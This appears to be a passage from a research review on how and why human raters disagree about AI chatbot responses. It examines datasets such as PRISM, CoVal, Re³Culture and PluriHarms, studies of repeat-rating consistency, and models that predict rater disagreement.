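Similar candidate responses may also have kept disagreement between raters from showing in PRISM, as they can on political requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." If every candidate response is secular, a religious rater can't choose one that draws on faith.

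To find out what people would choose from a wider range, the researchers prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. On 70% of the prompts, two responses expressed values at opposite ends of an Inglehart–Welzel dimension and the third was balanced. A fourth response came from Meta's Llama 3.3 without special instructions. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose their favourite response to each of 20 prompts, in a language of their country.

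The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. They left out choices of the Llama response, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, these averages clustered around 0.5. But a substantial share of people in every country fell into each of the four combinations, such as traditional and self-expressive.

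Some of this spread could be noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person's average on a dimension is based on at most about seven choices. People who chose at random from the three prepared responses would often average above or below 0.5, and about 17% of them would fall into each of the four combinations. Researchers could check by testing whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

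An average score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because someone who always chooses the balanced response could get the same score as someone who chooses a religious response about bereavement and a secular one about schooling.

#### What the models left out

Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which values each answer expressed. In English, the models' averages fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% might still like the models' answers, but their favourite responses tended to be more traditional, or more concerned with security, than these models' usual answers.

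The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

This similarity carries over to preference datasets, because developers usually get candidate responses by asking models the same question several times. When the researchers drew four responses from a model this way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%.

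A large difference between groups can look small when the responses they disagree about are rarely among the options. Suppose religious and secular raters split as sharply as in the earlier example whenever they see a traditional response, and otherwise make the same choices. Religion then explains 36% of the variance in choices where a traditional response appears, but if one appears in only 15% of cases, the average across all cases is about 5%.

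PRISM's answers differ little from one another, even though they came from 21 models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used an AI judge to pick the answers closest to a chosen value, such as traditional values, and trained models on those picks. The models then expressed that value hardly more often than before, presumably because the answers were so similar.

To fix this, the researchers asked a single model to write "four responses that represent diverse values". At least one response then expressed traditional values in 60% of cases and survival values in 53%. When they repeated the training with these responses, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge made all of these choices, so the experiment shows what a dataset can teach a model. Human raters might react less consistently.

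The result weakens earlier evidence from the HUMAINE study. Political groups ranked chatbots in much the same order in that study, but this may be partly because the chatbots gave politically similar answers.

Varied responses show how people would split if chatbots offered a traditional answer, which matters to a developer deciding what a chatbot should say. But a developer who only wants to know how often raters disagree about a chatbot's current answers should have them rate those answers.

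### Disagreement with OpenAI's rules

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the roughly 1,000 CoVal participants each saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI chose prompts where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer, and had a model write responses from different points of view. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

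Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This list shows where raters differ from OpenAI's rules as GPT-5 Thinking applies them, not where raters differ from each other. If every participant wants an explicit love story and the rules favour declining to write it, the gap is as large as possible even though the participants all agree.

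High agreement with the rules limits how much raters can disagree with each other. If participants side with GPT-5 Thinking on 80% of comparisons between two responses, two randomly chosen participants must agree with each other at least 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Low agreement with the rules is much less informative. If participants side with GPT-5 Thinking only half the time, they may be split evenly on every comparison, or unanimous on every comparison and reject its choice on half of them. Two participants could then agree with each other anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time.

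OpenAI says disagreements among participants are important but leaves them to future research. It also points out that GPT-5 Thinking had already trained on data related to human preferences, which may have affected how the model read the rules.

#### Criteria that conflict

The criteria in CoVal show in more detail how these participants differ. For each prompt, participants rated six supplied criteria, and any they wrote themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the dataset has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each.

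Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another is that it should explain the Islamic context. In another prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion for the response is a clear moral objection, and another is a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Both of these criteria received positive average ratings.

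A positive average rating can hide strong disagreement, just as a country's average survey answer can. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so a conflict between two written criteria may involve just two people. The six criteria OpenAI supplied are better evidence of disagreement because several people rated each one. CoVal includes the ratings, so researchers could calculate how much people differ on each criterion and whether they divide by country or religion.

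Raters can disagree about whether a response meets a criterion even when the criterion seems clear. Hitzig and colleagues gave both GPT-5 models full credit for affirming same-sex relationships in their responses to the parent who wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay", despite the blank in one response and the traditional script in the other. A rater who wanted clear affirmation could reasonably have failed both.

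### Values in general and in a particular case

Predictions from value surveys assume that people's general values carry over to particular requests. Yao and colleagues tested this with Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed questionnaires, including one on Schwartz's ten values, then picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they ranked the values that should guide the answer and wrote the answer they thought best, rather than choosing between AI responses.

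Someone whose questionnaire shows that they care more about self-direction than conformity should usually rank self-direction higher when both values are relevant to a question, such as one about leaving a family business. The questionnaires predicted the order of such pairs correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were less accurate when they used the questionnaire of another participant with very different values, so the questionnaires contained some information about individuals.

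Measurement error could explain part of the weakness. People described their values in many different ways, and the researchers used a language model to match these descriptions to Schwartz's ten values. But even if half of the resulting pairs were pure noise, accuracy on the other half would be only 56%.

People's priorities also changed with the subject. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15). On questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.36 against 0.12). This supports forecasting disagreement by request type and suggests that a single score for each value is too crude.

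The 53% figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1. The earlier forecasts assumed a correlation of 0.5 between survey answers and ratings, which corresponds to ordering 67% of pairs correctly. The comparison is imperfect because Yao and colleagues studied the order of values within one person, while the forecasts concern differences between people. But if the correlation were also 0.1 between people, a trait that explains 30% of the variance in survey answers would explain about 0.3% of the variance in ratings instead of about 8%.

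A survey question about the same subject as the request should predict raters' choices better. For example, someone's view on whether homosexuality is justifiable is much more closely related to the parent's request than their general attachment to tradition. Re³Culture has no comparable test of such questions.

People with different values may also want the same response. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. As raters, they would probably choose the same response.

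### Party and country predictions

None of these projects directly tested the predictions from political psychology and cross-cultural surveys. The table shows the closest evidence for each prediction.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parties split widely on a few issues, such as gun laws | OpenAI's gaps on political content | No test: the gaps are with OpenAI's rules, and PRISM didn't ask about party |
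| Most people prefer a balanced answer to a one-sided one | Criteria in CoVal and wishes in PRISM | Some support |
| Most disagreement is between people in the same country | The spread within each of Zhang, Milli and colleagues' five countries | Probably right, but some of the spread may be noise |
| Countries differ more over religion and sexuality than over jobs | No comparison of countries by subject | No test |
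| General values reveal little about choices on particular requests | The 53% figure from Re³Culture | Supported |

#### Balance

Participants in CoVal judged an answer on whether universal basic income would help the American economy. On average, they wanted arguments for and against, and rated a clear, one-sided stance negatively. In PRISM, 18% of people said they did not want chatbots to be biased or influence users, and very few wanted the opposite. Both results fit the finding by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall that Americans of different parties preferred answers without a political slant.

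Some PRISM participants complained of bias towards a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of bias towards a "woke/liberal" one. Similarly, each side in the Beirut study thought the same news coverage favoured its opponents. However, the PRISM participants may have been thinking of different chatbots or of things they had read, so their complaints don't show that they would disagree about the same answer.

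#### Country

Re³Culture supports the idea that a country's average hides large differences within the country. On the Schwartz questionnaire, groups within a country, such as age groups, differed by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 between countries. Smaller groups have noisier averages, which inflates the first figure, but noise can't explain all of it, because limiting the sample to one group distorted the estimate of a country's values more than taking a random subset did. The second figure may be unusually small because three of the four countries share a Confucian heritage. Hanel and colleagues compared 60 countries and found that people differed much more by country than by age.

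Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether culture helps explain safety ratings in eight datasets. They grouped raters' countries into the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which puts countries with similar values and histories together. Adding zone improved the statistical model in six of the datasets, including PRISM. On average, zone explained about 5% of the differences in raters' overall strictness, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity combined.

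This is evidence that culture affects strictness. It doesn't show that cultures disagree more about religion than about careers, because the analysis has no term for how people in a zone react to a particular subject. In PRISM, the difference could also come from what people in each zone chose to talk about.

CoVal hints that country matters little for many requests. Hitzig and colleagues used the original participants' criteria to score new responses to 140 of the prompts, then asked people to rank those responses. The scores identified the preferred response in a little over 60% of comparisons, both for 685 of the original participants and for 297 new people from 31 countries. If people from different countries wanted very different things, the criteria should have predicted the new group's rankings less well. But all the new responses were versions of the crowd's original favourite, so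 they probably gave people little to disagree about.

#### A test with existing data

Community Alignment may be the best data for a direct test. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released this preference dataset after their survey, and it is the one in which Movva and colleagues found stable tastes for lists or paragraphs. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and three of the four responses to each opening prompt came from the request for diverse values. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues offer these prompts as a resource for studying disagreement, but their own main results come from the survey.

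Researchers could sort the prompts by subject and calculate how much of the variance in choices lies between countries for each subject. They could learn little from a single prompt, because if ten raters come equally from five countries, chance alone will put about 44% of the variance between countries. They would need to pool many prompts and compare the result with shuffled rater profiles, as Prabhakaran and colleagues do. They would also need to check that people from different countries had judged the same responses, since two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

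The surveys predict that differences between countries will account for a larger share of rater disagreement on prompts about religion and sexuality than on prompts about jobs or technology. If the shares turn out to be equal, similarity between the candidate responses would be a weak explanation, because this dataset was designed to avoid it.

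## What happens when the same person rates twice

Raters' traits leave much of their disagreement unexplained. The direct way to find out whether the rest is settled opinion or guesswork is to ask the same people the same question again. Their answers show how much of the disagreement is stable:

stable share = 1 − (disagreement with oneself / disagreement with other people)

Suppose two raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater who answers again contradicts their earlier choice 20% of the time. The stable share of the disagreement is then 60% (1 − 20/50), so a trait such as religion can't explain more than 60% of the variance.

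The formula assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers and haven't changed their minds. Memory makes them look too consistent, and a real change of mind looks like noise. Researchers should also swap the positions of the two responses for the second rating, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the one on the left will appear to have consistent preferences.

### Absent, improvised and settled preferences

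Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters contradict themselves for different reasons. A rater with an absent preference has no view and answers only because the task requires it. A rater with an improvised preference cares about something in the response, but judges it by whatever comes to mind at the time, as Zaller thought survey respondents do. A settled preference stays the same when the question is asked again, even in different words. Some inconsistent ratings have a simpler cause, such as misreading the response.

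A reward model can reasonably learn the weak preference of someone who would choose response A on 75% of occasions, but it has nothing to learn from someone with no preference. The first person will give the same answer twice 62.5% of the time and the second 50% of the time, so a single repeat isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

PRISM has no planned repeat ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly identical material. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of those 136 pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, response and model, and the scores in these differed by 35 points on average.

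One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules for burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 and 15. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by the probable reason for the inconsistency:

| Content | Cases | Absent preference | Improvised preference | Task error | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
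| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and similar tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Raters sometimes improvise a preference when asked for a rating. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another.

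The pattern in the table mostly reflects the coding rules. The coders considered the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, so they were bound to classify greetings as absent preferences. If someone had scored a political answer 10, 50 and 100, the coders would probably have called the preference improvised. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that absent and improvised preferences can produce identical ratings.

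The 44 cases also can't show which subjects produce the most inconsistency, because the researchers selected only repeats with large gaps. Greetings may outnumber value-laden cases 18 to four just because people type "Hello" often.

Some of the ratings may not have come from separate occasions. After the opening message, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two responses from the same model together, and a model can produce the same text twice. Several of the 44 prompts, such as a thank-you for helpful advice, clearly come from the middle of a conversation. Someone who gives identical responses 100 and 50 on one screen may not have read both, or may have thought they had to pick a winner, but they haven't changed their mind over time. Even ratings from separate conversations were probably close together, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average. Participants also moved a slider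 without seeing the number, which could account for some of the smaller gaps.

The 19.9% figure depends heavily on which pairs count as repeats. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues used nearly 44,000 pairs and found gaps of at least 15 points in 55% of them. If the larger pool includes different answers to the same opening prompt, many of those gaps only reflect people liking one answer more than another. Even among the original 136 pairs, only 65 had identical responses.

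### Similar requests in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's harm scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons, or 35.7%.

However, the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, they thought a question about which personal details a school records was more intrusive than one about how it records grades. About 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected, so in those cases the raters were noticing a real difference.

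The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

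A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may still have seen a difference in meaning. On average, they scored the version about ignoring alarms 15 points higher, which purely random answers would not produce. The pair with the fewest large gaps, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, averaged only 6 points out of 100 in both versions, which left little room for inconsistency.

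### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent raters affect verdicts about harm. For each person, they compared how much scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts the same person had rated. Raters whose relative variation was below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher than those above it. The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five and reported that removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They concluded that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive.

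Raters can look inconsistent on this measure without contradicting themselves. A rater who distinguishes buying a gun legally from smuggling one will give varied scores and may look inconsistent, while a rater who condemns every prompt about guns will look consistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove some of the more careful readers. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the 13-point gap.

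The 18.6% seems to combine two simulations. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed 11, for a total of 28. Removing the less consistent half alone changed 11% of verdicts. Most of the prompts are borderline, so removing a random half of raters would probably change some verdicts too. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how many changed because of inconsistency.

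Raters' age, race, gender, politics, religion and psychological scores did not clearly predict how consistently they rated, so a developer can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Filtering out inconsistent raters would make the panel stricter, though it would probably not remove one demographic group in particular. Filtering is therefore partly a decision about values, even if the developer thinks of it as quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

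### Planned repeats

Studies that plan repeat ratings avoid many of these problems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Ten returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

When people rated the same answers a second time, they preferred the same one 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. They were judging answers to their own questions, so imagining a different user the second time can't explain why some choices changed.

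The 59% is a little better than it looks because raters could also say that the answers were about the same, which they did in 18% of the main study's judgements. Someone guessing the second time would therefore match their original choice only about 41% of the time. With so few people and pairs, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but the researchers still used only strong preferences to build and test their model.

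In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices up to 20 times over two weeks, switching the patients' positions. People chose their usual patient about 99% of the time in easy cases and 86% to 88% in contested ones.

The table applies the formula to this study and to the four language tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues had workers repeat after two weeks. The workers changed about a quarter of their answers on those tasks. The kidney figures are estimates from published averages and spreads.

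| Judgement | Two people disagree | Same person disagrees with earlier answer | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 32% | 26% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 36% | 31% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41% | 27% | 34% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Who gets the kidney? (easy cases) | About 1% | About 1% | About 0% |
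| Who gets the kidney? (contested cases) | 40–50% | 17–20% | 56–61% |

People were less consistent with themselves on the contested kidney cases than on the easy ones, but disagreement between people increased even more. Most of the disagreement about contested cases was therefore stable, while the little disagreement about easy cases was almost all noise. Forecasts based on values predict this pattern.

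The language tasks don't fit this pattern, because the stable share was lower for offensive language than for whether one sentence follows from another. But the sample was small, and choosing texts that had divided earlier raters probably brought in many confusing ones. The kidney choices may have been unusually easy to repeat because each patient's description contained only five facts. A rater could choose the patient who would gain the most years of life every time, but few people have such a simple rule for comparing two long AI responses.

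### When a changed answer is a change of mind

Some inconsistency reflects real changes in how people decide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed 6% to 20% of their answers, and they did so more often when a choice involved more trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for the same person differed more as the time between sessions increased, which suggests that some people's reasoning gradually changed. Some came to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear direction. A developer might want to use someone's later answers if that person has thought the question through, but they are no better than the earlier ones if the person is just tired. Only 404 of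 the 1,410 people who started the study passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, so ordinary raters may be less consistent.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested raters for *choice blindness*, which is people's failure to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. Fifty people compared AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people detected none of their swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally rejected, so a convincing written explanation doesn't prove that a preference is settled. However, the experiment did not test whether people would choose the same response again, which they might do even if they had forgotten their first choice.

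*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to judge how similar two AI responses were, then repeated some pairs after a delay with the order reversed. Their answers were highly stable. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference because raters don't have to decide what they want from the response.

### Contested topics and stable disagreement

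These studies don't show that disagreement about contested AI requests is stable, because none of them tested whether people choose between AI responses as consistently on contested requests as on everyday ones. One round of ratings could still reveal a reliable gap between religious and secular raters over the parent's request about "our beliefs on being gay", but the same people would have to rate again to show whether the rest of the disagreement is stable.

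Researchers could include both the parent's request and the soup recipe among the items they repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, in different sessions where possible, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. The results would also show the most that raters' traits could explain. If religion explained 10% of the disagreement about the parent's request, it would account for half of the stable disagreement with a stable share of 20%, but a sixth with a stable share of 60%.

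## How well models predict who will disagree

Repeated ratings from large panels are expensive, so several teams have trained models to predict disagreement from existing ratings. Some models predict which items will split raters, and others predict how a particular rater will judge an item. The second task is harder. A model might correctly predict that raters will split evenly over an essay on abortion but be unable to predict which side any of them will take.

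### Predicting a spread of scores

Zhang and colleagues hand-coded disagreements and linked many of them to length and format. They also used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to train distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single number.

One version gives each response a mean score and a variance. The gap between two responses' scores therefore has a distribution, which the model converts into the expected share of raters giving each answer. A gap below 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and variances to bring the expected shares close to the real ones.

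Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is 1, the model predicts that 13% of raters will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 45%. A standard reward model would give the responses equal scores in both cases.

This method needs ratings of how strong each preference is. With only wins and losses, a 60–40 split fits a mean gap of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 just as well as a mean gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels for the quality of each response.

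For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The result is 0.16 if the model predicts that 40% of raters will choose each extreme, and zero if it predicts that everyone will choose 3.

The models were tested using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of responses that strongly split raters as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

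| Reward model | MultiPref: AUROC for splits | MultiPref: picks the preferred response | HelpSteer2: AUROC for splits | HelpSteer2: picks the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on combined ratings | 0.458 | 66% | 0.482 | 68% |
| Standard, trained on every rating | 0.438 | 65% | 0.489 | 68% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 66% | 0.582 | 68% |
| Share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.648 | 66% |

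The best distributional model on each dataset beats the best standard model in the table by 0.16, with little or no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. The gain over guessing is smaller, at 0.12 and 0.15, because the standard models did slightly worse than chance. The test treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a prediction that raters would disagree, but standard models scored divisive pairs about as far apart as other pairs.

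An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but modest. Suppose 15% of pairs split raters, and a developer collects extra ratings for the 20% of pairs that the model ranks as most divisive. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for pairs that split raters and pairs that don't, the developer will find about 35% of the splits, compared with 20% from a random sample of the same size.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposing camps poorly. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several peaks, and on HelpSteer2 it did so more often as human disagreement increased. But two peaks don't show how the camps differ, for example in religion or in how much detail they like.

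### Clues in the text

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict the variance of ratings from the text alone. On three large datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic comments, the best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, respectively.

Some of the shortfall comes from having few raters. If 80% of people would call a comment harmless, five raters will all call it harmless about a third of the time, giving a measured variance of zero. The hateful comments had about 11 ratings each, compared with four or five for the others, which may be why their variance was the easiest to predict.

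Zhang and Çöltekin also measured how far raters divided into opposing camps:

opposition index = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

An April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news scored the maximum of 1 on the index, because three raters called it inoffensive, three called it offensive and nobody chose the middle option. The models tended to underestimate the index for comments like this. This limits their use for predicting structured disagreement, where the main aim is to find opposing groups of raters.

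Simple features of the wording seem even less informative. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, for example by deciding whether a speech was about taxes. They tested whether six features predicted disagreement among the three of them: length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns and errors such as typos. Only length had a significant effect, and they disagreed more about longer texts.

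The analysis compared texts only with others from the same study, so it can't show whether some topics divide people more than others. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that disagreement depends on how a text relates to the question. In one study, coders had to decide whether routine thanks in a parliamentary speech counted as emotive rhetoric. Counting negations or rare words wouldn't reveal that difficulty.

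Disagreement among AI models was a better predictor of human disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models classify the same texts. In the seven studies with the most reliable human coding, two randomly drawn models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the humans agreed and 25% of the time on texts where the humans disagreed. The other seven studies showed a similar difference.

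A single model's judgment is much less useful for predicting whether raters will disagree. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare responses, it picked a winner for 76% of the strongly divisive pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the pairs raters had agreed on. Both figures were 65% in HelpSteer2.

A panel of models is probably better at detecting unclear questions than conflicts of values. Clearer instructions for one of the political science tasks raised agreement among the three humans from 0.27 to 0.64, so much of their disagreement had come from the instructions. Models tend to share the secular outlook that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found, so a panel could be unanimous about a response that divides religious and secular raters.

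### Why group averages mislead about individuals

A developer might predict an individual rater's response by starting with the average for that rater's group. This risks the ecological fallacy of assuming that a pattern in group averages also describes the individuals in those groups.

Suppose women flag 55% of comments as toxic and men flag 45%. Half of each group is strict and half is lenient:

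| | Strict raters flag | Lenient raters flag | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Men | 80% | 10% | 45% |

No woman in this example resembles the average woman. Someone who knows only a rater's gender should guess "toxic" for every woman and "not toxic" for every man, and will be right 55% of the time. Someone who instead knows only whether the rater is strict will be right 85% of the time, and also learning the rater's gender wouldn't change any of their guesses.

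*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that adding layers for demographic groups did not significantly improve models' predictions of how individual raters judged toxic content.

Group forecasts are useful despite the fallacy. In the example, gender correctly predicts that women will flag 10 percentage points more comments than men, even though it is a poor predictor of what any one woman will flag. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a model that needs no information about raters beyond their group, and it improved predictions of toxicity at the group level. A developer who wants to know whether religious and secular raters will disagree about a request needs this kind of forecast, not a prediction for each person.

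### Traits that work as name tags

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether demographics help predict a person's ratings when the model is already told who the rater is. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 147,648 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts, and the safety of the chatbot conversations in DICES-350. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

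Demographics slightly improved the model's predictions of how raters it had already seen would judge new texts. Each rater's ID number helped much more, and adding demographics to it brought no further improvement. For new raters, demographics hardly helped.

If the model had learned how people of a certain age or race tend to judge texts, that knowledge should have helped it predict new raters' judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore suspected that it was using the four traits to identify individual raters. A panel might include only one Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, so her profile would identify her as surely as an ID number. They compared raters with unique profiles to raters with common ones. Demographics clearly improved predictions for raters with unique profiles but made no consistent difference for the others.

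Traits may still matter despite this result. The five tasks mixed many subjects, so a trait that matters only for comments about race would have had little effect on the overall scores. The researchers also had no information on religion or party, the traits that research on values links most closely to disputes about purity and policy.

### Past ratings and written descriptions of values

A *value profile* is a short description, written by a language model, of the values that might explain some of a person's ratings. A second model uses the profile to predict that person's other ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared this method with giving the second model the person's past ratings or demographics instead. They tested it on people whose ratings had not been used to train the second model.

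The value of each kind of information was measured by how much it raised the probability the model gave to a person's actual answers. For example, if the probability of an answer rises from 50% to 60%, the information is worth log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits.

Past ratings were the most informative. The best of the written profiles kept more than 70% of the information in past ratings in all four large datasets. Demographics usually gave only a small and insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive, which is consistent with political psychology.

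Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups by value profile. On DICES, two groups kept 60% of the useful information about raters, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Groups based on values predicted ratings better than the best demographic groups of a similar size.

Some of this success may come from predicting rater leniency. Homan and colleagues found large differences in strictness among DICES raters, so the two groups could mostly be strict raters and lenient ones. Knowing a rater's group would then help predict their next safety rating, but not their choice between two responses. PRISM was the only dataset in the comparison with choices between chatbot responses, and its results were too noisy to show how much of the success leniency explains.

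The written profiles also differ from self-reported values, which predicted little in Re³Culture. Sorensen and colleagues inferred values from ratings on the same task, so a profile could include whatever mattered for that task. A developer who replaces past ratings with a values questionnaire shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Raters' inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters changed 26% of their answers for offensive texts when asked again. If raters randomly changed their answers to a yes-or-no question at that rate, a perfect model of each person would be right only 74% to 85% of the time, depending on how the uncertainty is spread across texts.

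### When demographics help

Other studies have found demographics more useful. *Everyone's Voice Matters* found that adding raters' gender, ethnicity and education to the text helped predict disagreement in five datasets on subjects such as politeness and social norms.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* introduced DEM-MoE, a model made up of many small networks called experts. For each rating, it combines the text with the rater's identity and demographics, then selects two or three experts to make the prediction. Raters with similar backgrounds can therefore share experts. The design is meant to help the model learn how groups judge texts, instead of treating age or race as extra words in the input.

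DEM-MoE did best on datasets where raters often disagreed and their traits predicted their ratings, such as the toxic comments dataset. On DICES, where traits had less influence, a version of Llama trained on the ratings did better. In four of the five datasets, between 85% and 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data, so much of DEM-MoE's success there could come from learning individual raters' patterns. The toxic comments results are better evidence that the demographic structure itself helped, because the overlap was only 40% and DEM-MoE still beat every other model for every demographic group.

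A newer model, DiADEM, predicted disagreement well on DICES. It learns how much weight to give each demographic trait, and its training penalises errors in the predicted amount of disagreement about each item. *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual disagreement, and found that DiADEM gave the most weight to race and age.

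This is strong evidence that models can predict which conversations split raters, but weaker evidence that race and age cause the splits, because a model can also learn from the text that a conversation is divisive. DICES has few raters, so combinations of traits could again be identifying individual raters. GRASP had also shown no clear age effect in part of the same dataset.

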